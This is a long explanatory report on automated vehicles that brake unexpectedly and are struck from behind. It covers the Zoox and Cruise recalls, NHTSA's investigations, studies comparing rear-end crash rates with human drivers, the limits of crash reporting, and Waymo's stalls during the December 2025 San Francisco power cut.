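The Zoox investigation started with two crashes four days apart. Both Zoox vehicles were Toyota Highlanders fitted with the company's own system, and each had a safety driver. Zoox explained to NHTSA why its software had braked, and Platform Aeronaut, a website that republishes SGO reports, has the companies' accounts of the crashes.

On 24 April 2024, a Zoox car was turning right at low speed in the Las Vegas area. Zoox said that the software "braked unnecessarily hard" for a cyclist next to the car. According to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30610-7578*, the safety driver then took over. A motorcyclist behind had accelerated, apparently to overtake, and hit the car's left rear corner.

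Shepardson and Sophia reported for Reuters that, according to Zoox's recall filing, the hard braking generally occurred when the car had just received a green light and a cyclist was in or near the adjacent crosswalk. This is much like the case of the cyclist waiting at the kerb. A driver turning right has to watch for people in the crosswalk, so it was reasonable for the software to allow for the cyclist, but Zoox said it had reacted too strongly.

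The Las Vegas report gives the car's speed as 2 mph. At that speed, a car braking at NHTSA's 0.4 g threshold stops in about ten centimetres, which is unlikely to surprise anyone. Either the company recorded the speed after most of the braking was over, or the motorcyclist's mistake was expecting the car to pull away.

The second crash happened in San Francisco on 28 April, just before 1 p.m. in clear weather. According to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30610-7589* (2024), a Zoox car waited at a red light, entered the intersection on green and began to bear right at about 7 mph. A motorcyclist who was lane-splitting (riding between lines of traffic) came up quickly behind it and moved from the left side of the lane to the right. The car braked, the safety driver took over, and the motorcycle hit the car's right rear corner. The rider scraped his hands, declined medical help and left.

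The SGO report records that the car braked but gives no reason. Only the recall filing, eleven months later, explains that the software had incorrectly predicted a collision with the motorcyclist. A reader of the SGO report alone could easily have assumed that the car had braked for a pedestrian or that the rider had misjudged the gap.

In both crashes the safety driver intervened after the car had started to brake, too late to help. At Uber, the operator was there to brake if the software failed to. A safety driver can't protect against needless braking in the same way, because they would have to press the accelerator within a fraction of a second to cancel it, before knowing why the car is stopping.

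### How braking to avoid a collision can cause one

Braking helps with a danger ahead because it lowers the speed at which the car and the danger approach each other, but it raises the speed at which a vehicle behind approaches the car. If a car is moving at 7 mph and a motorcycle behind it at 15 mph, they are closing at 8 mph. If the car stops and the rider does not react, they close at 15 mph, and the impact has about three and a half times the energy of one at 8 mph.

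Braking also changes where the car will be. At 7 mph a car travels 3.1 metres in a second, but if it brakes at 0.4 g it stops after 1.2 metres. After one second its rear bumper is nearly two metres further back than a rider would have expected, and a rider who had planned to pass a metre behind the bumper hits it. Zoox has not published how hard the San Francisco car braked, so this only illustrates the size of the effect. In both crashes the motorcycle hit a rear corner of the car, on the side towards which the rider was moving, as one would expect if he had almost cleared it. This does not prove that he would have got past if the car had kept going.

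Braking for a person behind is sometimes right. If the motorcyclist is about to overtake and cut in, slowing down gives him room, but it is harmful if he stays behind. The planner therefore has to predict which he will do, and a wrong prediction may cause the collision that the braking was meant to prevent.

In the San Francisco crash, the person whose movements the software misjudged was also the one who got hurt, whereas a false alarm about the cyclist at the kerb does her no harm. The Las Vegas crash was closer to the ordinary case, since the car braked for one person and a different person hit it.

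Making the software more cautious by having it assume worse behaviour from others would not have solved the problem, because a planner that assumes a rider may cut in at any moment will brake for more of the riders who don't. When the software can't tell where someone behind is heading, holding a steady speed and position is often safer, because that person has usually planned for the car to continue as before.

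In *Information Request ID PE24015-1* (2024), NHTSA raises the concern that people behind a Zoox car could not reasonably anticipate the braking. A driver who sees a pedestrian step out can guess that the car in front will stop, but he has no such cue on the road ahead if it brakes because of something he is doing.

### What the companies said in their defence

Neither company accepted that its cars had a safety defect. Cruise filed its recall after NHTSA asked for one in July 2024, and wrote that it did "not agree with NHTSA's conclusion" but wanted to resolve the investigation. Cruise counted eight collisions between June 2021 and October 2023 that "may be related" to the problem, while NHTSA counted ten, and neither explained the difference.

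Cruise's main argument was that its cars rarely braked unexpectedly, at a rate "much lower than a human driver". It based this comparison on human-driving datasets that it did not name in the recall report. The claim could well be true, because human drivers brake hard for many reasons, including inattention, which does not affect a computer.

To make the comparison, Cruise would have needed a count of unexpected braking by human drivers, but deceleration data doesn't show whether anyone expected the braking. If Cruise counted only the braking it judged unexpected in its own cars and compared that with all hard braking by humans, its cars would almost automatically have looked better. The roads also matter, because a car in central San Francisco has more to brake for than one on a suburban highway. Without the data, an outsider can't tell whether Cruise dealt with these problems.

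Even a fair comparison of rates would not show how dangerous each event was. Human drivers mostly brake hard for things that the driver behind can also see. A small number of unexpected stops might cause more rear-end crashes than a larger number of predictable ones.

Zoox told NHTSA that neither of its two issues was a defect or an unreasonable risk, because the injuries were minor and the situations rarely arose. The injuries were minor, but a motorcyclist who falls at an intersection is lucky to only scrape his hands. "Rare" is also an odd description of a pattern that caused two crashes in four days in a fleet of this size, though the timing may have been partly chance. In Zoox's data, NHTSA found two more collisions that the cars had contributed to, including one that the SGO had not required Zoox to report.

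Zoox's later record gave it a better argument. It took interim measures the day after each crash, then updated its test cars in July 2024 and its driverless robotaxis that November. It reported no further occurrences up to February 2025, and had never seen one in the driverless robotaxis. But the interim measures were also protecting the cars for some of that time. The Robot Report's *Zoox issues voluntary software recall for 258 vehicles* (2025) quotes the company as saying that it had also introduced "operational mitigations" and given its safety drivers and remote staff extra training, so the absence of new crashes can't be credited to the software alone.

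Both companies had finished repairing their cars before they filed the recalls. According to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Hard Braking* (2025), all the affected driverless Zoox vehicles had the new software by 7 November 2024, four months before the recall. The companies also owned the vehicles, so they had no customers to notify. Filing cost them little compared with fighting the agency. A company in that position has good reason to agree to a recall even if it thinks it would win the argument, so the two filings are weak evidence of who was right.

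### What an outsider can check

The public file establishes that the behaviour existed. Both companies described it themselves in filings to a federal agency, and they had no reason to invent a fault. Readers can also look up the SGO reports NHTSA relied on, ten for Cruise and three for Zoox, though the San Francisco report shows that such reports may reveal little about the software.

No one can calculate from the file how common the behaviour was. NHTSA asked both companies for their monthly mileage but left it out of the closing summaries. It also asked how many of Cruise's 7,632 events were responses to people behind the car, but did not report the number. Cruise's total includes justified braking, so it would be a poor measure of overcaution even if the mileage were public.

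The two companies also cannot be compared, because NHTSA defined an incident differently for each. For Cruise, it counted any braking above 0.4 g for a road user who was not ahead, while for Zoox it counted such braking only if the car and another road user came into contact. NHTSA also asked Zoox for its total number of hard-braking events but did not publish it. During the Cruise investigation, NHTSA gathered information from five other operators as well. That comparison would be the most useful, since it could show whether Cruise was unusual, but the closing summary does not include the results.

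Some of this secrecy comes from the companies. Zoox's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) asked NHTSA to keep all of an additional response secret indefinitely, because it contained details of how the system perceives, predicts and plans. Competitors could presumably learn something from those details, but it is harder to see what they would gain from a monthly count of hard stops per mile.

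There is even less evidence that the repairs worked. NHTSA closed the Cruise case partly because the company had shown it data on "a reduced occurrence of hard braking incidents" after software updates. The reduction may mean that the cars had fewer false alarms, or that they also braked hard less often when they needed to. NHTSA published no figures that would show which was true.

In October 2023, with the braking investigation still open, NHTSA began another into whether Cruise cars were careful enough around pedestrians. It found five collisions with pedestrians, three of them with injuries. In every case the car had tried to avoid the crash. Nothing in the public file connects these collisions to the braking updates. The two investigations do show that regulators could suspect the same fleet of being so cautious that it endangered people behind it, and also of not being cautious enough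 around pedestrians.

Cruise's repaired software never built up much of a driving record. The company had stopped driving in October 2023 and resumed in May 2024 with human supervisors. By January 2025 it had ceased operations, and none of its software was running on public roads.

### A left turn in San Francisco

Cruise had already recalled 80 vehicles in 2022 because of one hard stop. On 3 June that year, a driverless Cruise car was making an unprotected left turn, across oncoming traffic without a green arrow. An oncoming car approached at about 40 mph in a 25 mph lane reserved for buses and vehicles turning right. The Cruise car predicted that the oncoming car would turn right into the street the Cruise car was entering, and braked hard to avoid a frontal collision. The other car went straight and hit the Cruise car's right rear side. NBC San Diego reported minor injuries.

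The software's prediction assumed that the other driver would behave reasonably and turn right from the right-turn lane. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022) defends the prediction on those grounds and says that the software chose the option with "the least potential for a serious collision" at the time. The police found the other driver most at fault.

But the oncoming car's speed was a reason to doubt that it would turn. A right turn at a city corner might have a radius of 15 metres, and taking it at 40 mph would require a sideways acceleration of about 21 metres per second squared, more than twice what ordinary tyres can provide. The driver would have had to slow to below about 20 mph first, and Cruise did not say whether he was slowing. If he wasn't, the software gave too much weight to the lane and too little to the car's motion, much as Uber's software had predicted that Herzberg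 would follow the lane while she walked across it.

The braking came from a safety feature that Cruise called the *reflexive planner*, which could brake hard to prevent a severe crash. After the crash, Cruise suspended unprotected left turns and reduced the area in which its cars drove. It gradually resumed the turns after a software update on 6 July, and said that the new version would have chosen a path that avoided the collision.

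Cruise stressed that this had happened only once in more than 123,560 such driverless turns. That rate covers only crashes of this kind, so it excludes any cases in which the reflexive planner stopped a car in the middle of an intersection and nobody hit it.

Zoox had a related crash less than a month after filing its hard-braking recall. On 8 April 2025, one of its empty robotaxis in Las Vegas predicted that a car approaching from the side would continue forward, so it slowed and steered right. The other driver had stopped to let it pass, and the two vehicles collided. Claims Journal (2025) reported that Zoox recalled 270 vehicles and updated the software. As in the Cruise case, where the software relied on another driver to obey the lane markings, the car took evasive action against a movement that did not happen.

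### May Mobility's braking limit

Companies rarely disclose the numbers their planners use. May Mobility, which operates automated minivans, did so in an SGO report about a crash in Arlington, Texas, in December 2025. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30413-13468* (2026) describes a minivan that began to turn right after a light went green, then braked to yield when a pedestrian entered the crosswalk from the far side of the intersection. The driver behind accelerated from almost a standstill to 13.6 mph in 2.5 seconds, hit the minivan, and slowed only after the impact. Nobody reported an injury.

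The minivan's software followed a fixed rule. When a pedestrian was in the crosswalk, it calculated the deceleration needed to stop before the crosswalk, and the minivan yielded if that was below a limit, apparently 3.5 metres per second squared.

The required deceleration is *v*²/(2*d*), where *v* is the vehicle's speed and *d* is its distance from the crosswalk. At 5 metres per second (11 mph) and 4 metres from the crosswalk, it is 3.1 m/s², so the minivan would brake. At the same speed and 8 metres away, it is 1.6 m/s². If May Mobility lowered the limit to 2 m/s², the minivan would still yield gently from 8 metres away, but it would not yield from 4 metres.

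May Mobility lowered the limit but did not give the new value. Until the change was ready on 12 January 2026, its operators drove through every intersection manually. The company said the purpose was to stop the minivan from braking for pedestrians who were still far from its lane.

The limit is based on how hard the vehicle must brake, not on how far away the pedestrian is. If the lower value also applies to pedestrians close to the lane, the minivan will yield to fewer of them under this rule, and another part of the software will have to protect the rest. The report does not cover that. A more direct fix would have been to estimate when the pedestrian would reach the minivan's lane and to yield only if the two might meet.

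This crash also shows a weakness in NHTSA's count of hard braking. If the minivan kept to its braking limit of 3.5, it never reached the agency's threshold of 3.92. The threshold can therefore miss needless braking that ends in a crash, and it also counts a good deal of necessary braking. In Arlington, the timing of the braking seems to have mattered more than its force. The minivan had just moved off from a light, as the Zoox car in San Francisco had, and the driver behind was accelerating, expecting it to keep going.

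### False braking in driver-assistance systems

Cars with driver assistance, which a person must supervise at all times, also brake for dangers that are not there. In February 2022 NHTSA opened an inquiry into "phantom braking" in Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y, after 354 complaints. It closed the inquiry on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action from Tesla. It had counted about 25,900 incidents among 695,000 cars but identified no collisions. Typically the car lost 10 to 20 mph at highway speed over one to three seconds, and the driver pressed the accelerator to override the braking. Reports had also become rare, falling to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. NHTSA said that closing the inquiry was not a finding that no defect exists. Tesla has faced lawsuits over the same behaviour in the United States and Germany, according to The Robot Report. NHTSA is still investigating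 false alarms in automatic emergency braking, a separate system that watches for imminent collisions. Its *Information Request ID EA25006-01* (2026) to Daimler Trucks concerns 32 reports of these false alarms in Freightliner and Western Star vehicles.

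## What crash records show about automated vehicles struck from behind

The Cruise and Zoox recalls showed that an automated car can cause a rear-end crash by braking needlessly, but not whether this happens often enough to make automated cars more dangerous to follow than ordinary ones. Researchers have tried to find out by comparing how often other drivers hit automated cars and human-driven cars from behind. The early test fleets were hit at a much higher rate than human-driven cars. Waymo's driverless cars are now hit at about the same rate as human-driven cars, and perhaps a lower one. Whether braking explains the remaining crashes is harder to establish, because the records usually describe what the car was doing at the moment of impact and seldom how it had slowed down.

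### The early test fleets

Since 2014, California has required companies that test automated vehicles to report every collision that causes damage or injury, even a scratched bumper. Goodall (2021), in *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates*, used these reports up to March 2020. Police records leave out most collisions this minor, so Goodall compared the reports with a study that had put cameras and motion sensors in the cars of more than 3,500 volunteers, which also recorded collisions that nobody reported. The volunteers included too many young and old drivers, so Goodall weighted the results to match the ages of American drivers.

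Other drivers hit the automated cars from behind 17.2 times per million miles, compared with 3.6 times for the volunteers' cars. The automated rate falls to 14.5 without the 18 crashes in which a test driver had taken over from the software just before impact.

Part of the gap came from where the cars drove. The volunteers' rate rose to 7.6 in business and industrial districts, where companies tend to test. Waymo, which then tested mainly around suburban Mountain View, had a rate of 10.4, close enough to 7.6 that the difference could be chance. Cruise tested mainly in downtown San Francisco and had a rate of 43.6. Goodall could not rule out that cars in general are struck unusually often there. The volunteer study does little to settle this, because its rate for dense urban driving (6.6) is based on about five crashes.

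Goodall then separated the crashes by whether the struck car was moving. The last two rows of the table, which are not in the study, divide each company's overall rate using Goodall's counts of its stopped and moving crashes.

| Struck from behind, per million miles | While stopped | While moving |
|---|---|---|
| Human drivers, all roads | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| Human drivers, business and industrial districts | 1.8 | 6.5 |
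| Automated cars, all companies | 8.9 | 8.4 |
| Cruise | about 13 | about 31 |
| Waymo | about 8 | about 2 |

Automated cars were struck from behind while stopped at about five times the human rate in business districts, but the rate at which they were struck while moving was not clearly different from the human rate there. If hard braking were the main cause, one would expect followers to hit the cars while they were still slowing. Goodall concluded that if the cars' behaviour contributed at all, the likelier problem was when and where they stopped. Journalists had noticed, for instance, that the cars stopped completely before turning right on red, where a driver behind might expect them to keep rolling.

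This conclusion fits Waymo's early fleet much better than Cruise's. Waymo's cars were stationary in 37 of 47 such crashes, compared with 20 of 67 for Cruise. Cruise's rate of being struck while moving was more than four times the human rate in business districts, and Waymo's was about a third of it, so the pooled figure of 8.4 is not representative of either company. Unexpected slowing therefore remains a plausible explanation for many of Cruise's crashes, though "moving" also includes cars creeping forward at a steady speed.

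### Waymo's driverless cars

The best recent estimate comes from *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. The study started from the SGO reports that companies filed between July 2021 and December 2024. Many described contact so slight that no ordinary driver would have told the police. The researchers read the narratives of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one if the car had not carried expensive sensors and a well-known company's name. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes (22%) and kept both groups.

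The study could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, the one company that publishes detailed mileage. It compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same urban areas and years, using police-reported crashes and leaving out freeways.

Over about 50 million miles, other drivers hit a Waymo car from behind in 13 two-vehicle crashes that met the test. That is 0.26 crashes per million miles, compared with 0.43 for human drivers, a rate ratio of 0.60. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true ratios that fit the data, runs from 0.35 to 1.03, so the rate for Waymo's cars may be anywhere from 65% lower than the human rate to about equal to it. There is much stronger evidence that Waymo's cars run into the car ahead less often than human drivers do. They did so twice, for a rate ratio of 0.09 and an interval of 0.02 to 0.37.

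Human drivers would have had about 22 crashes over the same distance, so the 40% reduction amounts to about nine crashes. The researchers judged 209 rear-end crashes, across all companies, too minor to count. If they had counted nine more of Waymo's, the reduction would have disappeared. Police had some involvement in 16% of all the crashes the researchers judged too minor, which suggests that some were borderline, although officers may also take more interest in a robotaxi than in an ordinary car with the same damage.

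Waymo publishes a larger comparison that covers crashes with injuries. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver and had 82% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark. Of the crash types Waymo lists, front-to-rear crashes between vehicles showed the smallest reduction. Waymo had 88 of them against an expected 169, or 48% fewer, compared with 96% fewer vehicle-to-vehicle crashes at intersections. Front-to-rear crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, but only about a sixth of those involving human drivers.

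Waymo does not separate the crashes in which its car was the striking vehicle from those in which it was struck, but the IIHS figures allow a rough guess. In the human benchmark, half the vehicles in two-car rear-end crashes are struck vehicles, which makes about 85 of the expected 169. In the IIHS sample, other drivers hit the Waymo in 13 of 15 such crashes. If the same proportion holds here, Waymo's cars were struck in about 76 of the 88 crashes, about 10% fewer than the benchmark. Nearly all of the overall reduction would then come from Waymo's cars hitting other vehicles less often.

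Even this may make Waymo look better than it should. A rear-end crash often injures people in the car in front, but a robotaxi may be empty, so fewer of its crashes count as injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 driverless Waymo cars in their comparison had nobody inside. On the other hand, companies report alleged injuries that ordinary drivers might never mention to the police. Waymo adjusts its benchmark for this underreporting, using a national estimate that may not suit its cities.

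The evidence suggests that other drivers hit Waymo's driverless cars from behind about as often as they hit human-driven cars, or somewhat less often. It does not show that Waymo has reduced these crashes as much as it has reduced other kinds.

### Why a lopsided record proves little

In the federal crash reports up to June 2025, Wiacek found 446 rear-end crashes between an automated car and another vehicle. The automated car was struck from behind in 97% of them. For human drivers as a group, the figure must be 50%, because every two-car rear-end crash has one striking and one struck vehicle.

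A fleet can have a high share whether it is hit rarely or often. Over the same distance, a fleet that others hit 100 times and that hits others three times has a share of 97%, as does a fleet that others hit 400 times and that hits others 12 times. Drivers behind the first fleet have little cause for complaint, but the second fleet has a serious problem. Uber's early crash list, in which other vehicles had usually hit the Uber car, was ambiguous in the same way.

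Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used *quasi-induced exposure* to learn more from such data without knowing mileage. The method assumes that vehicles are struck in proportion to how much they are driven, so a group of cars that does 5% of the driving should make up about 5% of struck vehicles. It then divides the number of times a group strikes others by the number of times others strike it. This ratio, which is 1 for human drivers, measures how prone the group is to run into the car ahead.

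Jang found that driverless cars struck others about once for every eight times they were struck, a ratio of 0.121 with an interval of 0.05 to 0.23. The analysis covered 2021 to 2024 and included only crashes with an airbag deployment, a towed vehicle or an injury more serious than a complaint of pain. Without Waymo, the ratio was 0.143, but so few crashes remained that the interval ran from 0 to 0.45.

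Jang points out that abrupt braking would break the method's main assumption, which is that the number of times cars are struck measures their exposure. If braking doubled that number for automated cars, the corrected ratio would be 0.242, still only a quarter of the human figure. Braking would have to multiply the number by eight before automated cars were as prone as people to hit the car in front, so Jang's finding about striking is fairly secure. But because the method uses struck cars to measure exposure, it cannot also show whether automated cars are struck too often.

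Jang looked for signs of this bias in how the cars were moving. In most types of crash, automated cars were stationary at impact far more often than human-driven cars in the same position. In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, for example, 65% of automated cars were stationary, compared with 6% of human-driven ones. But in rear-end crashes, automated cars were stationary less often, at 52% compared with 65%. Jang interprets this as no sign of the bias. The test is weak because a car hit while braking is still moving. More crashes of this kind would lower the automated figure, and it is indeed lower than the human one.

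### Why the early and recent results differ

Goodall's rate of 17.2 includes every bump, while the IIHS rate of 0.26 includes only crashes serious enough to report to the police. Much of the gap between the two rates comes from this threshold.

Crash rates can be roughly compared under a similar reporting threshold. Until June 2025 the federal order covered almost any physical contact, much as California's rules did. Wiacek counted 256 crashes up to then in which someone rear-ended a driverless car from any company. Waymo alone had driven about 50 million driverless miles by the end of 2024. Dividing the crashes by those miles gives about five per million miles, and the true rate must be lower because the mileage leaves out the first half of 2025 and every other company. The rate for minor and serious crashes together therefore seems to have fallen by at least two-thirds since Goodall's study,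 and it is now below the 7.6 per million miles that Goodall found for human drivers in business districts.

Better software probably accounts for some of this fall, but the kind of driving changed too. Goodall studied test cars with a person at the wheel, while most recent crashes involve driverless taxis. In Wiacek's data, rear-end strikes make up 57% of crashes with a safety driver present and the ADS engaged, but only about a quarter of driverless crashes. Driverless taxis spend a lot of time picking up passengers at the kerb, where other vehicles sideswipe them or reverse into them. Those crashes reduce the rear-end share without making anyone safer.

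The mix of companies matters at least as much. Cruise supplied more than half of the crashes behind Goodall's result. The IIHS rate, the most reassuring number in this literature, excludes Cruise because it published no suitable mileage. Cruise had the worst early record and recalled its whole fleet for unexpected braking. There is no basis for applying Waymo's rate to Zoox, Tesla or any other company without that company's mileage.

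Miles are also a poor measure of how exposed a car is to this kind of crash. A car can be hit from behind only when another vehicle is following it, and mostly when it slows or stops. This situation arises far more often per mile downtown than in a quiet suburb. Among Goodall's human drivers, the rate of these crashes ranged from 0.5 per million miles in open residential areas to 7.6 in business districts, a fifteenfold difference unrelated to automation.

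Waymo weights its benchmark towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but the IIHS could match only whole urban areas. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS sample happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. Busy streets would tend to raise Waymo's rate of being hit, while low speeds would keep more of the hits below the reporting threshold, and it isn't clear which effect is larger. None of these studies had a count of stops made with another vehicle close behind, which would be a much better denominator.

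### What "stopped" can hide

In Wiacek's data, 78% of the driverless cars struck from behind had already stopped, 13% were moving at a low, steady speed, and 9% were decelerating. Among cars with a safety driver, 17% were decelerating. Across both groups, about 50 of 411 cars, or one in eight, were slowing down at impact. Braking may have contributed to more of the crashes than that, because some of the stopped cars could have braked abruptly just before they were hit.

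However, a car that brakes hard may well have stopped by the time the follower reaches it. Suppose both cars are travelling at speed *v*, the follower is behind by a time gap of *h* seconds, and its driver doesn't brake. If the front car brakes at a constant rate *a*, it stops after *v*/*a* seconds. The follower reaches it after *h* + *v*/(2*a*) seconds if it has stopped by then. So the front car is stationary at impact whenever *h* is greater than *v*/(2*a*).

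At 25 mph (11.2 m/s), that limit is 1.9 seconds for gentle braking (3 m/s²) and 0.8 seconds for hard braking (7 m/s²). A distracted driver following 1.5 seconds behind will therefore hit a gently braking car while it is still moving, but will hit a hard-braking car about 0.7 seconds after it has stopped. As a result, a crash report is more likely to describe the car in front as stopped if it braked abruptly.

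Most of the stopped cars had probably been standing for longer than that. Wiacek sorted the crashes by what the automated car was responding to, and the categories include ordinary reasons to stop, such as red lights, stop signs, traffic jams and yielding to cross traffic. But no category covers stops made without a good reason, and the categories don't show how long the car had been stationary or how hard it had braked.

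Two crashes in Tempe in the autumn of 2025 show how different the circumstances can be when an automated vehicle is struck from behind. In November, a Waymo car was waiting at a stop sign when a driver came up behind "at a high rate of speed" and hit its rear left side, according to the company's report to NHTSA. It is hard to see what the Waymo could have done differently. In October, another Waymo had almost finished a left turn onto a freeway ramp when it "began slowing", and the car directly behind ran into it. Waymo's account to NHTSA gives no reason where it describes the slowing, which might have been a response to traffic ahead or a false alarm. If the driver behind had arrived a second later, the Waymo might have been counted in the statistics as a stopped car, even though it had slowed in the same way.

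The sequence of events before a crash is more informative than a single label. Andriola and colleagues coded those sequences for their Cruise and Waymo crashes and compared them with 39,270 crashes of human-driven vehicles. In 89% of the crashes in which an automated car was turning right, it was hit from behind, whereas 61% of human drivers' right-turn crashes were angle collisions. In the most common automated sequence, the car began its right turn, stopped, yielded, and was then hit by the vehicle behind.

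They also found a cluster of crashes in which both cars had stopped and the driver behind then moved off into the stationary automated car. The human data had no equivalent cluster. Cruise accounted for 84% of these crashes. The driver behind, waiting to turn at a busy junction, probably looks left, sees a gap, assumes that the car in front has taken it and accelerates. A car that passes up gaps most people would take creates more chances for that mistake. This supports Goodall's suggestion that the timing of stops matters. In Wiacek's chart, these crashes would look like ordinary "stopped" crashes.

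Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios*, examined 322 California crashes of cars in autonomous mode and found that the rear was damaged most often. The rear corners were frequently damaged, which suggested to them that some drivers had been overtaking or changing lanes. Those drivers had seen the automated car but misjudged where it would be, as the motorcyclists in the two Zoox crashes seem to have done, so a longer following distance might not have helped them.

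### Who writes the reports, and what they leave out

Companies write the crash reports that California collects, as they do the federal ones, but a company representative must certify the California reports under penalty of perjury. The company still decides which details to include, and it has little reason to volunteer that its car braked unnecessarily.

Alam, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Patterns and Reporting Blind Spots*, used a language model to extract information from 970 California reports filed up to March 2026. The largest category, with 266 crashes (27%), was rear-end crashes in which the automated car had stopped. The reports attributed 83% of all crashes to the other road user, but details that would help a reader check those attributions were mostly missing. The automated car's speed before the crash was unavailable in 76% of cases and the other party's in 88%.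 The model may have missed some speeds that were in the reports, but the California form was never meant for reconstructing a crash.

Jang found direct evidence that the companies' wording can affect a count. Jang used a language model to code from the narratives which vehicle had struck the other, instructing it to consider only the points of contact and ignore fault. The separate data field for contact area showed the automated car as the striking vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model coded only seven of them that way. Jang therefore based the ratio of 0.121 on the contact data, since the narratives would have made the automated cars look even better.

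Narratives can also make a crash seem milder than it was. In 18% of the crashes with an airbag deployment, Jang's model classed the crash as too minor to report to the police because the text never mentioned the airbag. The same happened in 7.5% of the crashes with an injury. Human readers depend on the same texts, though Teoh and colleagues also checked the airbag field and counted every crash with a deployment as reportable. Their nine-crash margin would disappear with a small number of other omissions. They note that nearly all the narratives contained redactions and that companies had redacted some completely.

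Since 16 June 2025, the federal data have also covered fewer crashes, because NHTSA's amended order set a minimum level of property damage for reporting. This minimum is similar to the thresholds for reporting a crash to the police, which are typically about $1,000. Waymo (2025) had to combine separate federal files for the periods before and after the change when it updated its figures that September. Crashes with injuries are still included, so comparisons like Waymo's should be largely unaffected.

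The change makes abrupt braking harder to study. About four-fifths of the rear-end crashes in the IIHS sample were too minor to interest the police, and many similar ones will now go unreported. A fleet that starts braking needlessly will probably have many minor rear-end crashes before one causes an injury, and regulators used to be able to see those early crashes. On the other hand, researchers no longer have to sort through hundreds of trivial reports to make a fair comparison with human drivers. The change will also cause a drop in monthly rear-end reports after June 2025 that is unrelated to how the cars drive.

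### The death of a motorcyclist in Tempe

At 1:21 a.m. on 14 September 2025, an 18-year-old motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo car in Tempe. According to Waymo's report to NHTSA, the car was in the right-hand lane with its turn signal on, slowing to turn into a parking lot and yielding to a pedestrian on the sidewalk who was crossing the entrance. The motorcycle hit the rear left corner of the car, whose recorded speed was then 8 mph. The rider fell into the next lane, where a passing car struck him and drove on, and he died.

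Tempe Police's *Timeline Shows 19-Year-Old at Tempe Tavern Before Fatal Hit-and-Run* (2025) identifies the second car as a Chevrolet Camaro. Its 19-year-old driver turned herself in several hours later, and in December she had a felony charge pending for failing to stop.

Nothing in the public record suggests that Waymo's car was overcautious. A driver who turns across a sidewalk has to let pedestrians pass, and the car could have injured the pedestrian if it had kept going. Unlike Zoox after its Las Vegas crash, Waymo has not conceded that its car braked too hard, and by its account a careful human driver would also have slowed down.

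That account comes from Waymo, however, and omits facts needed to test it: how hard the car braked, how long its signal had been on and how fast the motorcycle was going. The police statement confirms that the rider collided with a turning self-driving car, but does not mention the pedestrian. The car may have been right to yield but slowed later or more sharply than it needed to. If it did not, a less cautious car could have avoided the crash only by putting the pedestrian at risk.

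Deaths and injuries like this one are easy to miss in rear-end statistics. Teoh and colleagues put every crash involving a motorcyclist in a separate category, whichever vehicle hit the other, and Waymo also lists motorcycle crashes separately. The rate ratio of 0.60 therefore covers people following a Waymo in a car or truck but excludes motorcyclists, whom abrupt braking is most likely to hurt. Waymo reports eight injury crashes with motorcycles up to June 2026, far fewer than the expected 43, but does not publish how many of the eight involved a rider hitting its car from behind.

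## Robotaxis stopped in traffic and at intersections

Crash records don't include robotaxis that block the road without crashing. On 20 December 2025, during a power cut in San Francisco, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or longer 1,593 times in eleven hours. One car blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late.

### Why a stopped car stays stopped

A human driver who stops when unsure usually edges forward after a few seconds, if only because drivers behind are honking. A robotaxi stays stopped until its software finds a path it rates as safe enough, or until someone helps. Often the software can't interpret the situation, so it sends a question to remote assistance and waits for an answer, a delay that nobody notices if it lasts only five seconds.

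The question may not get through if the car has lost its connection, and some systems may stop the car because the connection is lost. A fault can also make the ADS bring the car to a minimal risk condition, sometimes by stopping in its current lane. Any stopped car can trap the one behind it, even if the second car's software has no uncertainty about how to proceed.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith argues that a system is properly Level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits for an answer. If it just pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, he thinks Level 3 is arguably the better label. He has spent four years pushing for a minimum standard for the minimal risk condition.

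### The power cut of 20 December 2025

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then take turns. That rule relies on other drivers following it too, which not everyone does in a blackout. Sometimes a car also asks remote assistance to confirm that it should cross, and waits for the reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post published three days after the power cut, explains that the company introduced these checks early on "out of an abundance of caution" and that they had worked in smaller outages.

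Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which authorises robotaxi passenger services. Its cars detected the first dark signals at about noon and had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above normal and replies slowed, leaving some cars stopped at dark intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day.

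Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area at some point. The 1,593 stops each lasted at least two minutes and involved a car that, under the CPUC's definition, could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. A Waymo spokesperson put the number of retrievals at 62, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). KQED and SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a summary by the county transportation authority, both describe more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is the number of stops, which averaged nearly two per car.

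Waymo emphasises that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. This figure presumably includes cars that waited ten minutes before crossing, so it shows that they crossed safely but not that they did so promptly. If all 1,593 stops had happened at dark signals, there would have been about one stop for every four or five crossings. The true share is lower because Waymo attributes some stops to ordinary congestion and other people's erratic driving, but it did not say how many.

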